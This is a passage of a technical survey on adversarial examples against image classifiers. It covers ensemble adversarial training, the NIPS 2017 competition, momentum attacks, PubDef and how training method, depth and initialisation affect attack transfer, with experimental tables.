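Ensemble adversarial training leaves the attack as it is and changes where most of it is computed. The engineer starts with a few networks already trained on clean data and freezes their parameters. For each batch, the engineer picks a source at random from the frozen networks and the network in training, replaces half of the images with step_ll images computed on that source, and takes an ordinary training step with the correct labels. Leaving aside the exact weighting, the loss is

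$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+L(\theta,\ x+\delta_S(x),\ y)\big], \qquad S\in\{\theta, S_1,\dots,S_k\}.$$

When S is one of the frozen networks, the perturbation doesn't depend on θ, so the only way to lower that part of the loss is to classify the attacked image correctly. When S is the network in training, it can still lower the loss by making the perturbation weaker, but with k frozen networks this applies to only one attack in k + 1.

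Tramèr and colleagues trained three networks against attacks from frozen, undefended networks. The first, an Inception v3, was trained on attacks from another Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. The second, also an Inception v3, had those two sources plus an Inception ResNet v2. The third, an Inception ResNet v2, had an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2 as its sources.

The method can take less computation per batch than training on a network's own attacks, because the frozen networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set and reused. In these experiments the gradients weren't precomputed, so all the networks had to fit in memory together, which limited batches to 16 images on each of 50 machines. The Inception v3 networks also took longer to converge, needing 280 passes through the data compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' version.

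### A guarantee with a large condition

A defence against two or three known sources is useful only if it also works against sources the engineer has never seen. Tramèr and colleagues apply a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on some kinds of data performs on another kind. They treat each frozen source as a distribution of attacked images with correct labels, written A₁ to A_k, and the future attacker as one more distribution, A*. Informally, a network that withstands the training attacks has bounded error on A* if A* isn't much stronger on average than those attacks.

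The formal version applies to every network h in a class H at once. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\big|\hat R(h)-R^*(h)\big| \le \mathrm{disc}_H + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\rho)}{N}}\right).$$

Here R̂ is the average loss on the N training attacks, R* is the expected loss on future attacks, and R_N measures how easily networks in the class can fit random labels. R_N and the last term shrink as N grows, but the remaining term, the discrepancy, does not. For each source A_i, consider how often two networks in the class give the same answer on attacks from A_i and how often they do so on attacks from A*. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs of networks, averaged over the sources.

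The condition is therefore stricter than "not much stronger" suggests. A future attack that is no stronger than the training attacks, only different, can still produce a large discrepancy. A class of large networks probably contains pairs that agree on one kind of perturbation and disagree on another. The discrepancy then approaches 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound still helps explain why the choice of sources matters, and it holds for any perturbation, including those outside the L-infinity limit. For ImageNet, though, Tramèr and colleagues rely on experiments.

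### Results on ImageNet

They attacked the trained networks using three undefended networks not used in training: an Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet and a 101-layer ResNet. They also used all three together as a fourth source. They ran five attacks on each source, some one-step and some iterative, for 20 in total. The last column below shows the highest error rate from any of the 20, at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale.

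| Network | Training attacks | Error on clean images | Error on its own step_ll images | Worst error on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Its own | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Its own and 2 frozen sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Its own and 3 frozen sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
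| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Its own and 2 frozen sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Error rates under attack understate the improvement because they include mistakes on clean images. When trained only on its own attacks, Inception v3 made 18.8 points more errors under the worst transferred attack than on clean images. Training with two frozen source networks reduced this gap to 10.4 points. For Inception ResNet v2, the gap fell from 14.7 to 6.8 points. Clean error was 0.4 to 2.2 points higher than with one-step training, a modest increase.

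Adding a third frozen source when training Inception v3 barely reduced errors on transferred attacks (from 34.0% to 33.4%). Errors on its own step_ll images rose from 30.0% to 43.3%, since those images now made up only a quarter of the attacks in training. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the attacks from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources adds little. That seems right for these sources, which were all undefended and mostly closely related.

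Gradient masking also became milder after ensemble training. Step_ll reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the two Inception v3 networks, compared with 7% after one-step training. A further test on 500 images counted how many mutually orthogonal perturbations, all well aligned with the network's gradient, fooled each network. For the one-step-trained network at larger budgets, the test found none for about 80% of the images but at least 90 for most of the rest. Finding none can mean that the gradient was misleading. After ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such perturbations.

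These networks are still vulnerable to white-box attacks. Their error rates under the iterative and randomised versions were about the same as after one-step training, at around 65% for the randomised attack on Inception v3. The MNIST results were also mixed. For one convolutional network, the worst transferred attack caused 29.3% errors after one-step training, 17.2% after training with one frozen source and 14.5% with three. For a fully connected network, the worst error rate was 32.5% after one-step training, 38.6% with one frozen source and 29.8% with three.

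The ImageNet test was also limited. All of its held-out sources were undefended, and its strongest attack was plain FGSM, because iterative attacks of the time transferred poorly. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks from one of their ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks had little effect on the other. Later attacks from defended sources were more successful.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A public contest at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, tested the method more severely. Some teams submitted attacks and others defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on ImageNet-like photographs. The maximum change to each pixel value ranged from 4 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. A defence's score was its average accuracy across all the attacks.

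Tramèr and colleagues report that their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 submissions in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the network was 97.9% accurate without any attack, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. The team then released the network, which let other teams attack it with full access to its parameters, but most of the top defences in the final round were built on it.

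Defences with high average scores still had large weaknesses. The winner of the final round, which used a separate denoising method to remove suspected perturbations, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' network. Its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every submitted attack, including those aimed directly at the released network. Ensemble training, helped by randomisation, therefore held up fairly well against dozens of independent attackers, but a drop to 53.6% on easy images is still a serious failure for a security system.

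### The momentum attack

The team that won both attack tracks of the contest described its method in a paper. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed iterative FGSM so that each step follows the accumulated gradient instead of the latest one:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

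Dividing by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating. The constant μ sets how much of the previous g each step keeps. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where g is the sum of the normalised gradients so far. With μ = 0, the method is ordinary iterative FGSM.

Adversarial examples made by attacking several networks at once transferred better when the attack averaged the networks' logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) than when it averaged their probabilities or losses.

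The targets included the three ensemble-trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues had released. For each one, the source pool was the other six networks in the study (four undefended and two ensemble-trained). The perturbation budget was again 16 on the 0–255 scale. The figures below are the percentages of images that fooled the target, out of 1,000 that every network classified correctly when clean.

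| Ensemble-trained target | Momentum, one undefended source | FGSM, six sources | Iterative FGSM, six sources | Momentum, six sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 2 frozen sources | 15.1–26.1% | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, 3 frozen sources | 15.2–21.7% | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 7.8–15.7% | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

These percentages leave out mistakes on clean images, so Tramèr and colleagues' error rates need a rough conversion before the two can be compared. Their most damaging transferred attack raised the error rate of the Inception v3 with three frozen sources from 24.2% to 33.4%, so it fooled the network on about 12% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. The figures for the other two networks are about 14% and 9%. Dong and colleagues found similar rates when they used FGSM from a single undefended source, which suggests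 that the original measurements were sound. The momentum attack with six sources was roughly three times as successful.

The experiment doesn't show which factor mattered most, because the pool contained several networks and some of them were defended. Using more sources wasn't enough on its own, since FGSM with six sources did little better than FGSM with one. Momentum wasn't enough on its own either. The two ensemble-trained networks in the pool may have contributed a great deal, because both were trained the same way as the target, using attacks from some of the same frozen networks.

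*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of using a defended source. It tests nine attacks against 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of defences, at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The best attack from undefended sources lowered the targets' average accuracy by 4.61 points, while the best attack from a single defended source lowered it by 17.19. On 17 defended ImageNet networks, at a budget of 4, the corresponding drops were 3.67 and 8.15 points.

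*Defense That Attacks* found an effect in the same direction on ImageNet at a budget of 16. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks from standard networks and 13.16% against attacks from other adversarially trained networks. Most of the targets in these two studies weren't ensemble-trained, so the exact ratios may not apply to targets that were. But a test that uses only undefended sources, as Tramèr and colleagues' main test did, probably makes a defence look better than it is.

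### PubDef and a wider pool of sources

If attacks from defended networks are the dangerous ones, a defender can train on those as well. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) do this to defend against an attacker who downloads a public network, runs a known attack on it and sends the result to the target. They assume that this attacker can't train their own network or query the target many times. The defender has to keep the target's parameters secret and stop the remaining attacks by other means, such as query limits.

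They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a source and an attack method. In a small version with four public sources and PGD as the only attack, they trained four separate networks, each against one source. If the defender picks among these networks at random with optimal probabilities, and the attacker also plays optimally, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained against all four sources reached 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the source.

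PubDef builds on that result. It trains a network on clean images and on PGD images generated from a few fixed public networks, never on attacks against the network itself. The network therefore can't learn to weaken its training attacks by masking its gradients, but it also isn't trained to resist attacks aimed at it directly. The defender can generate every attack in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as much total computation as training against the network's own PGD attacks.

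The pool of sources differs from Tramèr and colleagues' in an important way. For CIFAR-10 it has one network from each of four groups:

- networks trained on clean data in the normal way
- networks adversarially trained within an L-infinity limit
- networks adversarially trained within an L2 limit
- networks trained to withstand ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur

The L2 group is missing for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) because suitable public networks were hard to find. PubDef is also a form of sequential adversarial training, since some of the attacks used to train a new network come from finished defended networks.

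Sitawarin and colleagues tested it with 11 attack methods on each of 24 public networks. Half of the networks were trained normally and half were trained for some kind of robustness. The table shows accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attack-network combinations. The middle row shows the best RobustBench network with the same architecture, which was trained to resist white-box attacks.

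| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

The ImageNet result depends a little on how training weights the different sources, ranging from 57.3% to 63.0% across the six weighting schemes tested, all far above 36.2%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls by less than two points compared with no defence, whereas white-box adversarial training loses 17 points.

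Three or four of the 24 test networks also supplied the attacks used in training. The selection procedure tested a first version of the defence against attacks from every public network, and swapped in a different source if one of them proved too damaging. This led to one swap for CIFAR-100, one for ImageNet and none for CIFAR-10. The method works well when its sources are carefully chosen, but much less well otherwise. When Sitawarin and colleagues instead chose one network at random from each group, accuracy under the worst attack on CIFAR-10 averaged 77.3%. When the random choice could leave groups out, it averaged 62.9%, which is lower than the accuracy of white-box adversarial training.

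Which sources matter is clearest from an experiment on CIFAR-10 that removed one group at a time.

| Sources used in training | Accuracy under the worst transferred attack |
|---|---|
| All four groups | 88.6% |
| Without the normally trained network | 83.4% |
| Without the L-infinity network | 80.6% |
| Without the L2 network | 60.1% |
| Without the corruption-trained network | 56.9% |

The undefended network contributed least because a network trained only against the corruption-trained source already classified over 80% of attacked images from the normal group correctly. Training against the L2 source also protected against L-infinity sources, but training against an L-infinity source gave little protection against L2 ones. Adding more networks from the same groups, up to all 24, raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Tramèr and colleagues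 had also found that extra sources added little. The two results are consistent if adding new kinds of source helps but adding more of the same kind doesn't.

Sitawarin and colleagues didn't include ensemble adversarial training in their comparison, so we can't tell from these figures how much of PubDef's advantage comes from the defended sources and how much from replacing step_ll with PGD. They also tested 33 attacks on several sources at once, the approach that had worked for Dong and colleagues. Accuracy under the strongest of these was 91.7%, so they were all weaker than the best single-source attack. Each attack used one network from each of the four groups, and Sitawarin and colleagues left more sophisticated attacks on several networks to later work.

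PubDef fails outside the setting it was designed for. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%, and an attacker who can send many queries can reduce it to zero or nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack that reads the target's class scores and uses 1,000 queries per image left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the white-box adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each input largely fixed this weakness. At the stronger noise setting, PubDef reached 79.8% under the attack and the adversarially trained network 78.9%, though PubDef's clean accuracy fell to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could assemble a training set, train a private source network and possibly use it to get past the defence.

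## Do attacks transfer best between networks trained in the same way?

The tests of ensemble training and PubDef suggest that the most dangerous attacks on a defended network come from other defended networks. Na and colleagues noticed this in small networks in 2017 and claimed that iterative attacks transfer well between networks trained with the same strategy and much less well otherwise. Later experiments mostly support the claim for defended targets. But attacks on undefended targets can transfer better from a network that has had a very small amount of adversarial training than from another undefended network.

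### The experiment with 20-layer networks

Na and colleagues trained undefended and defended 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. They trained the undefended networks only on clean images and the defended ones with Kurakin and colleagues' method, using step_ll images for half of each batch and perturbation limits (ε) of up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They trained one network of each kind as a target, then one of each kind as a source, starting the sources from different random parameters. The table shows the targets' accuracy at ε = 16.

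| Target | Source | Accuracy under iterative FGSM | Accuracy under one-step FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| Undefended | Defended | 60.1% | 31.6% |
| Defended | Undefended | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Defended | Defended | 28.5% | 82.7% |

Under the iterative attack, each target was far less accurate against a source trained in the same way, by 57 points for the undefended target and 27 points for the defended one. Testing the defended network only with attacks from an undefended source would have given about twice the accuracy it had against attacks from a defended source.

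Each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Na and colleagues repeated the test with the sources and targets swapped. The four accuracies under iterative FGSM became 4.1%, 54.8%, 61.2% and 25.3%, in the same order as in the table. No figure changed by more than 5.4 points, which is small compared with the gaps between matched and unmatched pairs.

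The training doesn't have to be identical for attacks to transfer well. The swapped test included defended networks trained with an extra penalty, which pulls the network's internal representation of an attacked image towards that of the clean image. Attacks from an ordinary defended network left a penalised one with 27.7% accuracy, and attacks from a penalised network left an ordinary defended one with 30.4%. Those figures are about as low as the ones between networks of the same type (25.3% for two ordinary networks and 36.1% for two penalised ones).

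### How similar are the perturbations?

Na and colleagues' explanation is that defended networks produce similar iterative perturbations. To test this, they computed the correlation between the pixel changes in perturbations from two networks. Iterative perturbations from two defended networks were more strongly correlated than those from a defended and an undefended network.

However, all of these correlations are small. In the workshop version of the paper, Na and colleagues plot them on an axis that runs only from about 0.04 to 0.09. If every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, a correlation of 0.09 means that two perturbations move roughly 54.5% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% for unrelated perturbations. Under the linear approximation behind FGSM, this overlap would make the transferred attack only about a tenth as strong as a white-box one.

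A white-box iterative attack fools networks of this kind with far fewer than 16 levels, so a tenth of a 16-level attack can still cause some errors, but it probably can't explain an accuracy as low as 28.5%. Comparing perturbations pixel by pixel may miss much of what they have in common, since two different patterns can push an image towards the same wrong class. The correlation is therefore a sign that the networks share weaknesses, but it is a poor measure of how many.

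Na and colleagues also didn't plot the correlation between two undefended networks, so their comparison is incomplete. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two independently trained networks were much less correlated when both had trained on FGSM images than when both were undefended. Training on FGSM images therefore doesn't make networks more alike in every respect. The two results are compatible because Mądry and colleagues compared gradients at single images, while Na and colleagues compared the end points of an iterative attack and used a different baseline.

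### Why one-step attacks behave differently

Under one-step FGSM, whether the source and target were trained in the same way hardly seems to matter. Attacks from the defended source were weaker against both targets than attacks from the undefended source. They left the defended target with 82.7% accuracy instead of 66.7%, and the undefended target with 31.6% instead of 16.2%. The simplest explanation is gradient masking in the defended source, which makes its one-step attacks weak against any target.

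Na and colleagues compared a network's gradient at a clean image with its gradient at the FGSM version of that image, using various budgets. On the defended network, the correlation between the gradients turned slightly negative at budgets between about 1 and 3 levels. At that distance, moving further in the original direction tends to lower the loss, so the attack starts to weaken. One-step FGSM with a budget of 16 continues past this point in the same direction, whereas iterative FGSM can change direction.

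Na and colleagues also concluded from the one-step results that networks trained in the same way end up with similar loss surfaces, because accuracy was high when attacks were transferred between two defended networks and low between two undefended ones. They may be right, but these results are weak evidence, since a source network with a misleading gradient would produce the same accuracies.

### Does the pattern survive stronger training?

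The defended networks in this experiment had trained only on one-step attacks, which raises a serious doubt about the finding. When Na and colleagues ran iterative FGSM on the defended 20-layer network with full access to its parameters, its accuracy fell to 0.0%. Two networks with the same weakness could easily be fooled by the same attacks. The finding would be much less interesting if it depended on a flaw of one-step training that better methods remove.

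Mądry and colleagues provide the best check because they trained the same architecture in three ways. They trained ResNets with layers ten times wider than usual on clean CIFAR-10 images, FGSM images, or PGD images made with seven steps of two pixel levels each. The budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale (0.031 on the 0–1 scale). They attacked each network with seven-step PGD examples made on source networks that had started from different random parameters.

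| Target | Clean images | Attack from undefended source | Attack from FGSM-trained source | Attack from PGD-trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM-trained | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD-trained | 87.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

Every target was most vulnerable to the source trained in the same way, and the same was true in a repeat test with a narrower ResNet. The pattern therefore isn't just a by-product of one-step training.

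The bottom row matters most for judging a defence. Attacks from an undefended copy lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.3 points, so it looks almost immune to transfer. Attacks from an independently trained, defended copy lower its accuracy by 23.1 points. The same seven-step attack with full access to the network lowers it by 37.3 points, so an attacker who trains their own defended copy can do more than 60% of the damage without seeing the target's parameters.

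Attacks from a defended network do not always transfer better than attacks from an undefended one. The FGSM-trained source was also defended, but its attacks lowered the PGD-trained target's accuracy by just one point, slightly less than those from the undefended source. Attacks on the FGSM-trained source naturally exploit the weaknesses that FGSM training left in it, and PGD training had already removed those weaknesses from the target. In a sequential scheme, training on attacks from a defended network may therefore do little to strengthen a successor that is already more robust.

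Attacks can also transfer poorly in absolute terms between networks trained in the same way. The PGD-trained target kept 64.2% accuracy against attacks from its matching source, while the undefended and FGSM-trained targets kept none. Mądry and colleagues emphasise that training against a stronger attack makes transfer between networks harder, even when both have had the same training.

The one-step results support the gradient-masking explanation. When FGSM examples were transferred from one FGSM-trained wide network to another, the target's accuracy was 92.2%, higher than its 90.3% on clean images. When they were transferred between two PGD-trained networks, the target's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 85.6% when the source was undefended. One-step attacks therefore follow the same pattern as iterative ones when training does not distort the source's gradients.

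The choice of attack still matters. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD for 30 steps on the loss function from the Carlini–Wagner attack. This attack was slightly stronger than the seven-step attack with full access to the PGD-trained network, leaving 46.8% accuracy instead of 50.0%. It was much weaker when transferred from the defended copy, leaving 78.7% instead of 64.2%. A test using only this attack would have made transfer from defended sources look less than half as damaging.

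### Larger and more recent networks

In both of these studies, the sources and targets had the same data and the same or nearly the same architecture, so they were alike in much more than their training. *RobustBlack* tests the idea on ImageNet with much more varied networks, at a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. Its single-source attacks use either an undefended or an adversarially trained version of the same wide ResNet. The targets were an undefended 50-layer ResNet and four defended networks, including large transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

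Against the undefended target, switching to defended sources lowered the attacks' success rate by 35.19 percentage points on average. Against the defended targets, it raised the rate by 6.42 points. The success rate here is the share of images on which the attack changes the target's answer. Three of the attacks show how much the effect varies:

| Attack | Undefended target: undefended → defended sources | Defended Swin-L target: undefended → defended sources |
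|---|---|---|
| GHOST (randomly varies the source's internal connections) | 49.36% → 17.95% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| BASES (weights several sources using the target's replies) | 81.08% → 17.94% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
| LGV (retrains the source briefly before attacking) | 87.39% → 81.34% | Little gain |

This gain is in the same direction as the CIFAR-10 results and the two studies mentioned earlier in which attacks from defended sources did several times as much damage to defended targets. The gain is only six points, but these targets are hard to attack by any means. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for testing defences with full access to the network, succeeds on only 25.98% of images against Swin-L, a large transformer. BASES with defended sources succeeds almost half as often.

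The BASES figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the defended sources included Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L that the same researchers had trained with the same recipe. GHOST is a cleaner test, because its only source was a convolutional network from a different group. It still became about 15 times as successful against Swin-L when that source was defended, so defending the source can help even when the two networks differ in architecture and exact training recipe.

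Another target combines the answers of a defended network and an undefended one to keep accuracy high on clean images. It ranks second of the nine defences that *RobustBlack* tests with AutoAttack, with 58.50% robust accuracy. Yet seven attacks that used undefended sources were more successful against it than against ordinary adversarially trained ResNets, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 25% to 38%. *RobustBlack* suggests that this happens because the undefended network shares weaknesses with the attackers' sources. That is only a hypothesis, but the matching account would predict it.

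The gradients of these networks follow a similar pattern. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of defended targets aligned more closely with those of defended sources than with those of undefended ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. This is better evidence of resemblance than Na and colleagues' correlations, because it comes from networks that really are robust to strong attacks.

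*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which compared 59 black-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, also found that attacks transfer better between networks trained with the same strategy. It attributes this to the networks relying on the same spatial frequencies, for example fine texture rather than broad shapes. This fits the shared-features account if the training method influences which features a network uses.

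### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that some adversarially trained networks are better sources for attacking an undefended network than another undefended network is. Matched training is therefore not the only factor in transfer. Their sources were 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet with PGD at L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 on the 0–1 scale, plus an undefended network with a budget of 0.

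The lower budgets are tiny. An L2 budget of 0.1, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet image, changes each value by less than a tenth of one pixel level. A network trained with that budget has almost no protection against ordinary attacks, so Springer and colleagues call it "slightly robust".

They made targeted attacks on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as its target, and allowed changes of up to 16 levels. The attack took 300 steps and combined momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing. The table shows how often some of the undefended target networks predicted the chosen class.

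| Undefended target | Source trained at 0 (undefended) | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained to match images with captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks from the source trained at 0.1 succeeded more often than those from the undefended one against every target tested, and untargeted attacks on convolutional networks improved as well. The change was most striking for transformers, on which targeted attacks from the undefended ResNet almost never worked. Success then fell as the source became more robust, though it peaked at a higher level of robustness for transformers than for convolutional networks. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was the same but weaker.

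The best strength depends on the loss the attack uses. These figures come from an attack that directly raises the source's score for the chosen class. When Springer and colleagues used the standard cross-entropy loss instead, the source trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 on eight of ten targets. "Slightly robust" therefore describes a range of strengths, and an attacker would have to find the best one by trial.

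Targeted attacks from the undefended source, however, didn't transfer at all to defended networks trained at an L2 budget of 3, even though the perturbations were larger than those the networks had been trained to withstand. Success rose substantially as the source became more robust, so a slightly robust source can't replace a strongly robust one when the target is well defended.

### Why a little robustness helps and a lot does not

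Springer and colleagues explain this by the features each network uses. An attack on an undefended network exploits the most fragile patterns first, because they give the largest change in the output for the smallest change in the image. Many of these patterns seem specific to one network, so another undefended network may not respond to them.

After a little adversarial training, the source no longer relies on its most fragile patterns. The attacker then has to disturb somewhat sturdier ones, which are more widely shared among undefended networks. After much stronger training, the source no longer uses most of the fragile patterns that undefended networks depend on. An attack computed on it changes only robust features, which are hard to alter with a perturbation of 16 levels. An undefended target still has plenty of evidence for the right answer in the undisturbed fragile patterns. A strongly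 defended target relies on the robust features instead, so the attack disturbs the features that decide its answer.

To test this account, Springer and colleagues altered one image until the source network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it would to a second, unrelated image. They then fed both images to another network and measured the cosine similarity between its internal responses. If the two networks use the same features, the other network should also respond similarly to both images.

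For VGG-16, the similarity was 0.333 when the source was undefended, 0.528 when it was trained at strength 0.1, and 0.333 again at strength 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206 at strengths between 0.25 and 0.5, then fell to 0.086. Similarity peaked at roughly the same strength as attack success, which is good support for the explanation. These results also suggest that two undefended networks may share fewer features than their shared adversarial examples imply. An attack can transfer between them because they share a few very fragile features, even though most of their internal responses hardly change.

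This experiment used only 50-layer ResNets as sources, so it doesn't show whether a slightly robust transformer would be as useful. It also doesn't establish what adversarial training removes, and Springer and colleagues describe the loss of fragile features as a hypothesis.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) addresses the same puzzle, starting from a lower bound on transfer like the one in *TRS*. It examines how the smoothness of the source and the similarity of the two networks' gradients jointly affect transfer, whereas earlier work had treated them separately. On this account, a little adversarial training could help by smoothing the source while its gradients are still similar to those of undefended targets. Stronger training would reduce transfer because the loss of similarity would outweigh the added smoothness. This trade-off doesn't arise when the target is defended, because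 more adversarial training brings the two networks' gradients closer together.

The two explanations are compatible, since a network that does not rely on fragile patterns will tend to have a smoother loss. They also help explain the odd result for LGV in *RobustBlack*. LGV first retrains its source at a high learning rate, and *RobustBlack* suggests that this removes some of the source's robustness. A defended source that has lost much of its robustness would behave like a slightly robust one. Its attacks would still work against undefended networks, as LGV's did with a success rate of 81.34%, but would no longer work well against defended ones.

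## How do depth and architecture affect transfer?

Two networks can differ in depth (the number of layers), width (the number of filters in each layer), architectural family (the design of the layers and their connections) and initialisation (the parameters from which training starts). Experiments often change several of these at once, which usually affects accuracy too. Where the variables can be separated, attacks transfer better between networks with a similar design or the same starting parameters. Depth and width have no consistent effect, although depth made a large difference in one experiment on defended networks.

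### Depth in defended networks

That experiment extends the work of Na and colleagues on 20-layer ResNets to networks with 56 and 110 layers. At each depth they trained some defended networks from the same starting parameters and others from different ones. They then computed iterative FGSM perturbations on each network for 128 CIFAR-10 test images and measured their correlation between networks. The correlation fell with depth for networks with different starting parameters but stayed high for networks with the same ones.

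Their accuracy figures show a similar drop in transfer. The table gives the accuracy of a defended target on iterative FGSM examples (ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale) from a source initialized with different parameters. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy with the source and target groups swapped.

| Source | 20 layers | 110 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | 28.5% / 25.3% | 73.2% / 72.7% |
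| Undefended | 55.8% / 61.2% | 70.5% / 80.5% |

At 20 layers, attacks transferred far better from a defended source than from an undefended one. At 110 layers, that advantage disappeared in one direction and shrank to about 8 points in the other. The exact size of the remaining advantage is unreliable, because each figure comes from a single pair of networks and the undefended source's result changed by 10 points when the direction was reversed. But the overall drop in transfer between defended networks is too large to be chance, and it also appears in networks trained with the extra penalty on differences between clean and attacked representations. Across all pairings of penalised and ordinary defended networks, the target's accuracy was 25.3% to 36.1% at 20 layers and 68.0% to 78.5% at 110.

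The deeper networks were still vulnerable to an attacker with full access. Iterative FGSM reduced the 110-layer defended network's accuracy to 9.2% at a budget of only 4 levels. An attacker who had only a separately trained copy was much less likely to find adversarial examples that fooled the defended network.

Na and colleagues attribute this to the greater degrees of freedom in larger networks. A larger network can fit the same training data in more ways, so two networks initialized separately are more likely to end up in different states, with different weaknesses. This fits the high correlation between networks that share an initialization, but other results count against it as a general explanation.

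Extra layers did not reduce transfer between separately trained copies of undefended networks, which suggests that depth alone is not enough to make networks diverge. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked ResNets with 56 and 164 layers, using a perturbation budget of 0.031 on the 0–1 pixel scale (about 8/255). On CIFAR-10, attacks from a separately trained copy fooled the 56-layer network on 85.9% of images and the 164-layer network on 85.7%. On CIFAR-100, the rate rose with depth, from 70.8% to 79.2%.

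Depth doesn't always prevent transfer between defended networks either. When Na and colleagues attacked their 110-layer defended network from a 110-layer source trained with ensemble adversarial training, the target's accuracy was 27.9%, about as low as between two defended 20-layer networks. With the groups swapped, it was 49.3%. These sources had as many parameters as the others, were also initialized separately, and were trained by a different method, yet their attacks transferred much better.

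The weak transfer may therefore have more to do with one-step training than with depth alone. A deeper network could have more room to develop irregularities that weaken its own one-step attacks, and an iterative attack might then exploit irregularities that another network lacks. Ensemble training reduces this gradient masking, which could explain why its networks made better sources. This explanation is a guess, and testing it would require PGD-trained networks of several depths. Na and colleagues suggest that ensemble-trained networks are better sources for a different reason, which is that they learn from more varied perturbations, so attacks on them are more general.

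The experiment also made the source and target deeper together, so it can't show whether a deep source produces weaker attacks, a deep target resists them better, or the two networks have become less alike.

### Shared starting parameters

The effect of initialisation is easier to isolate because Na and colleagues used the same 20-layer source networks to attack two groups of targets, only one of which had started from the same parameters as the sources. The table shows the targets' accuracy under iterative FGSM, again at ε = 16.

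| Target | Source | Shared start | Separate start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | Defended | 13.4% | 27.7% |
| Defended | Penalised | 18.2% | 30.4% |
| Penalised | Undefended | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| Defended | Undefended | 51.5% | 61.2% |
| Undefended | Defended | 45.9% | 54.8% |
| Undefended | Penalised | 44.7% | 54.3% |

A shared start lowered accuracy in all six rows, by 9 to 14 points. One row alone would be weak evidence, because swapping the groups had changed the accuracies of the 20-layer networks by up to 5.4 points, but six consistent results are fairly convincing. The training method still mattered more. An undefended source with a shared start lowered a defended target's accuracy less than a defended source with a separate start did.

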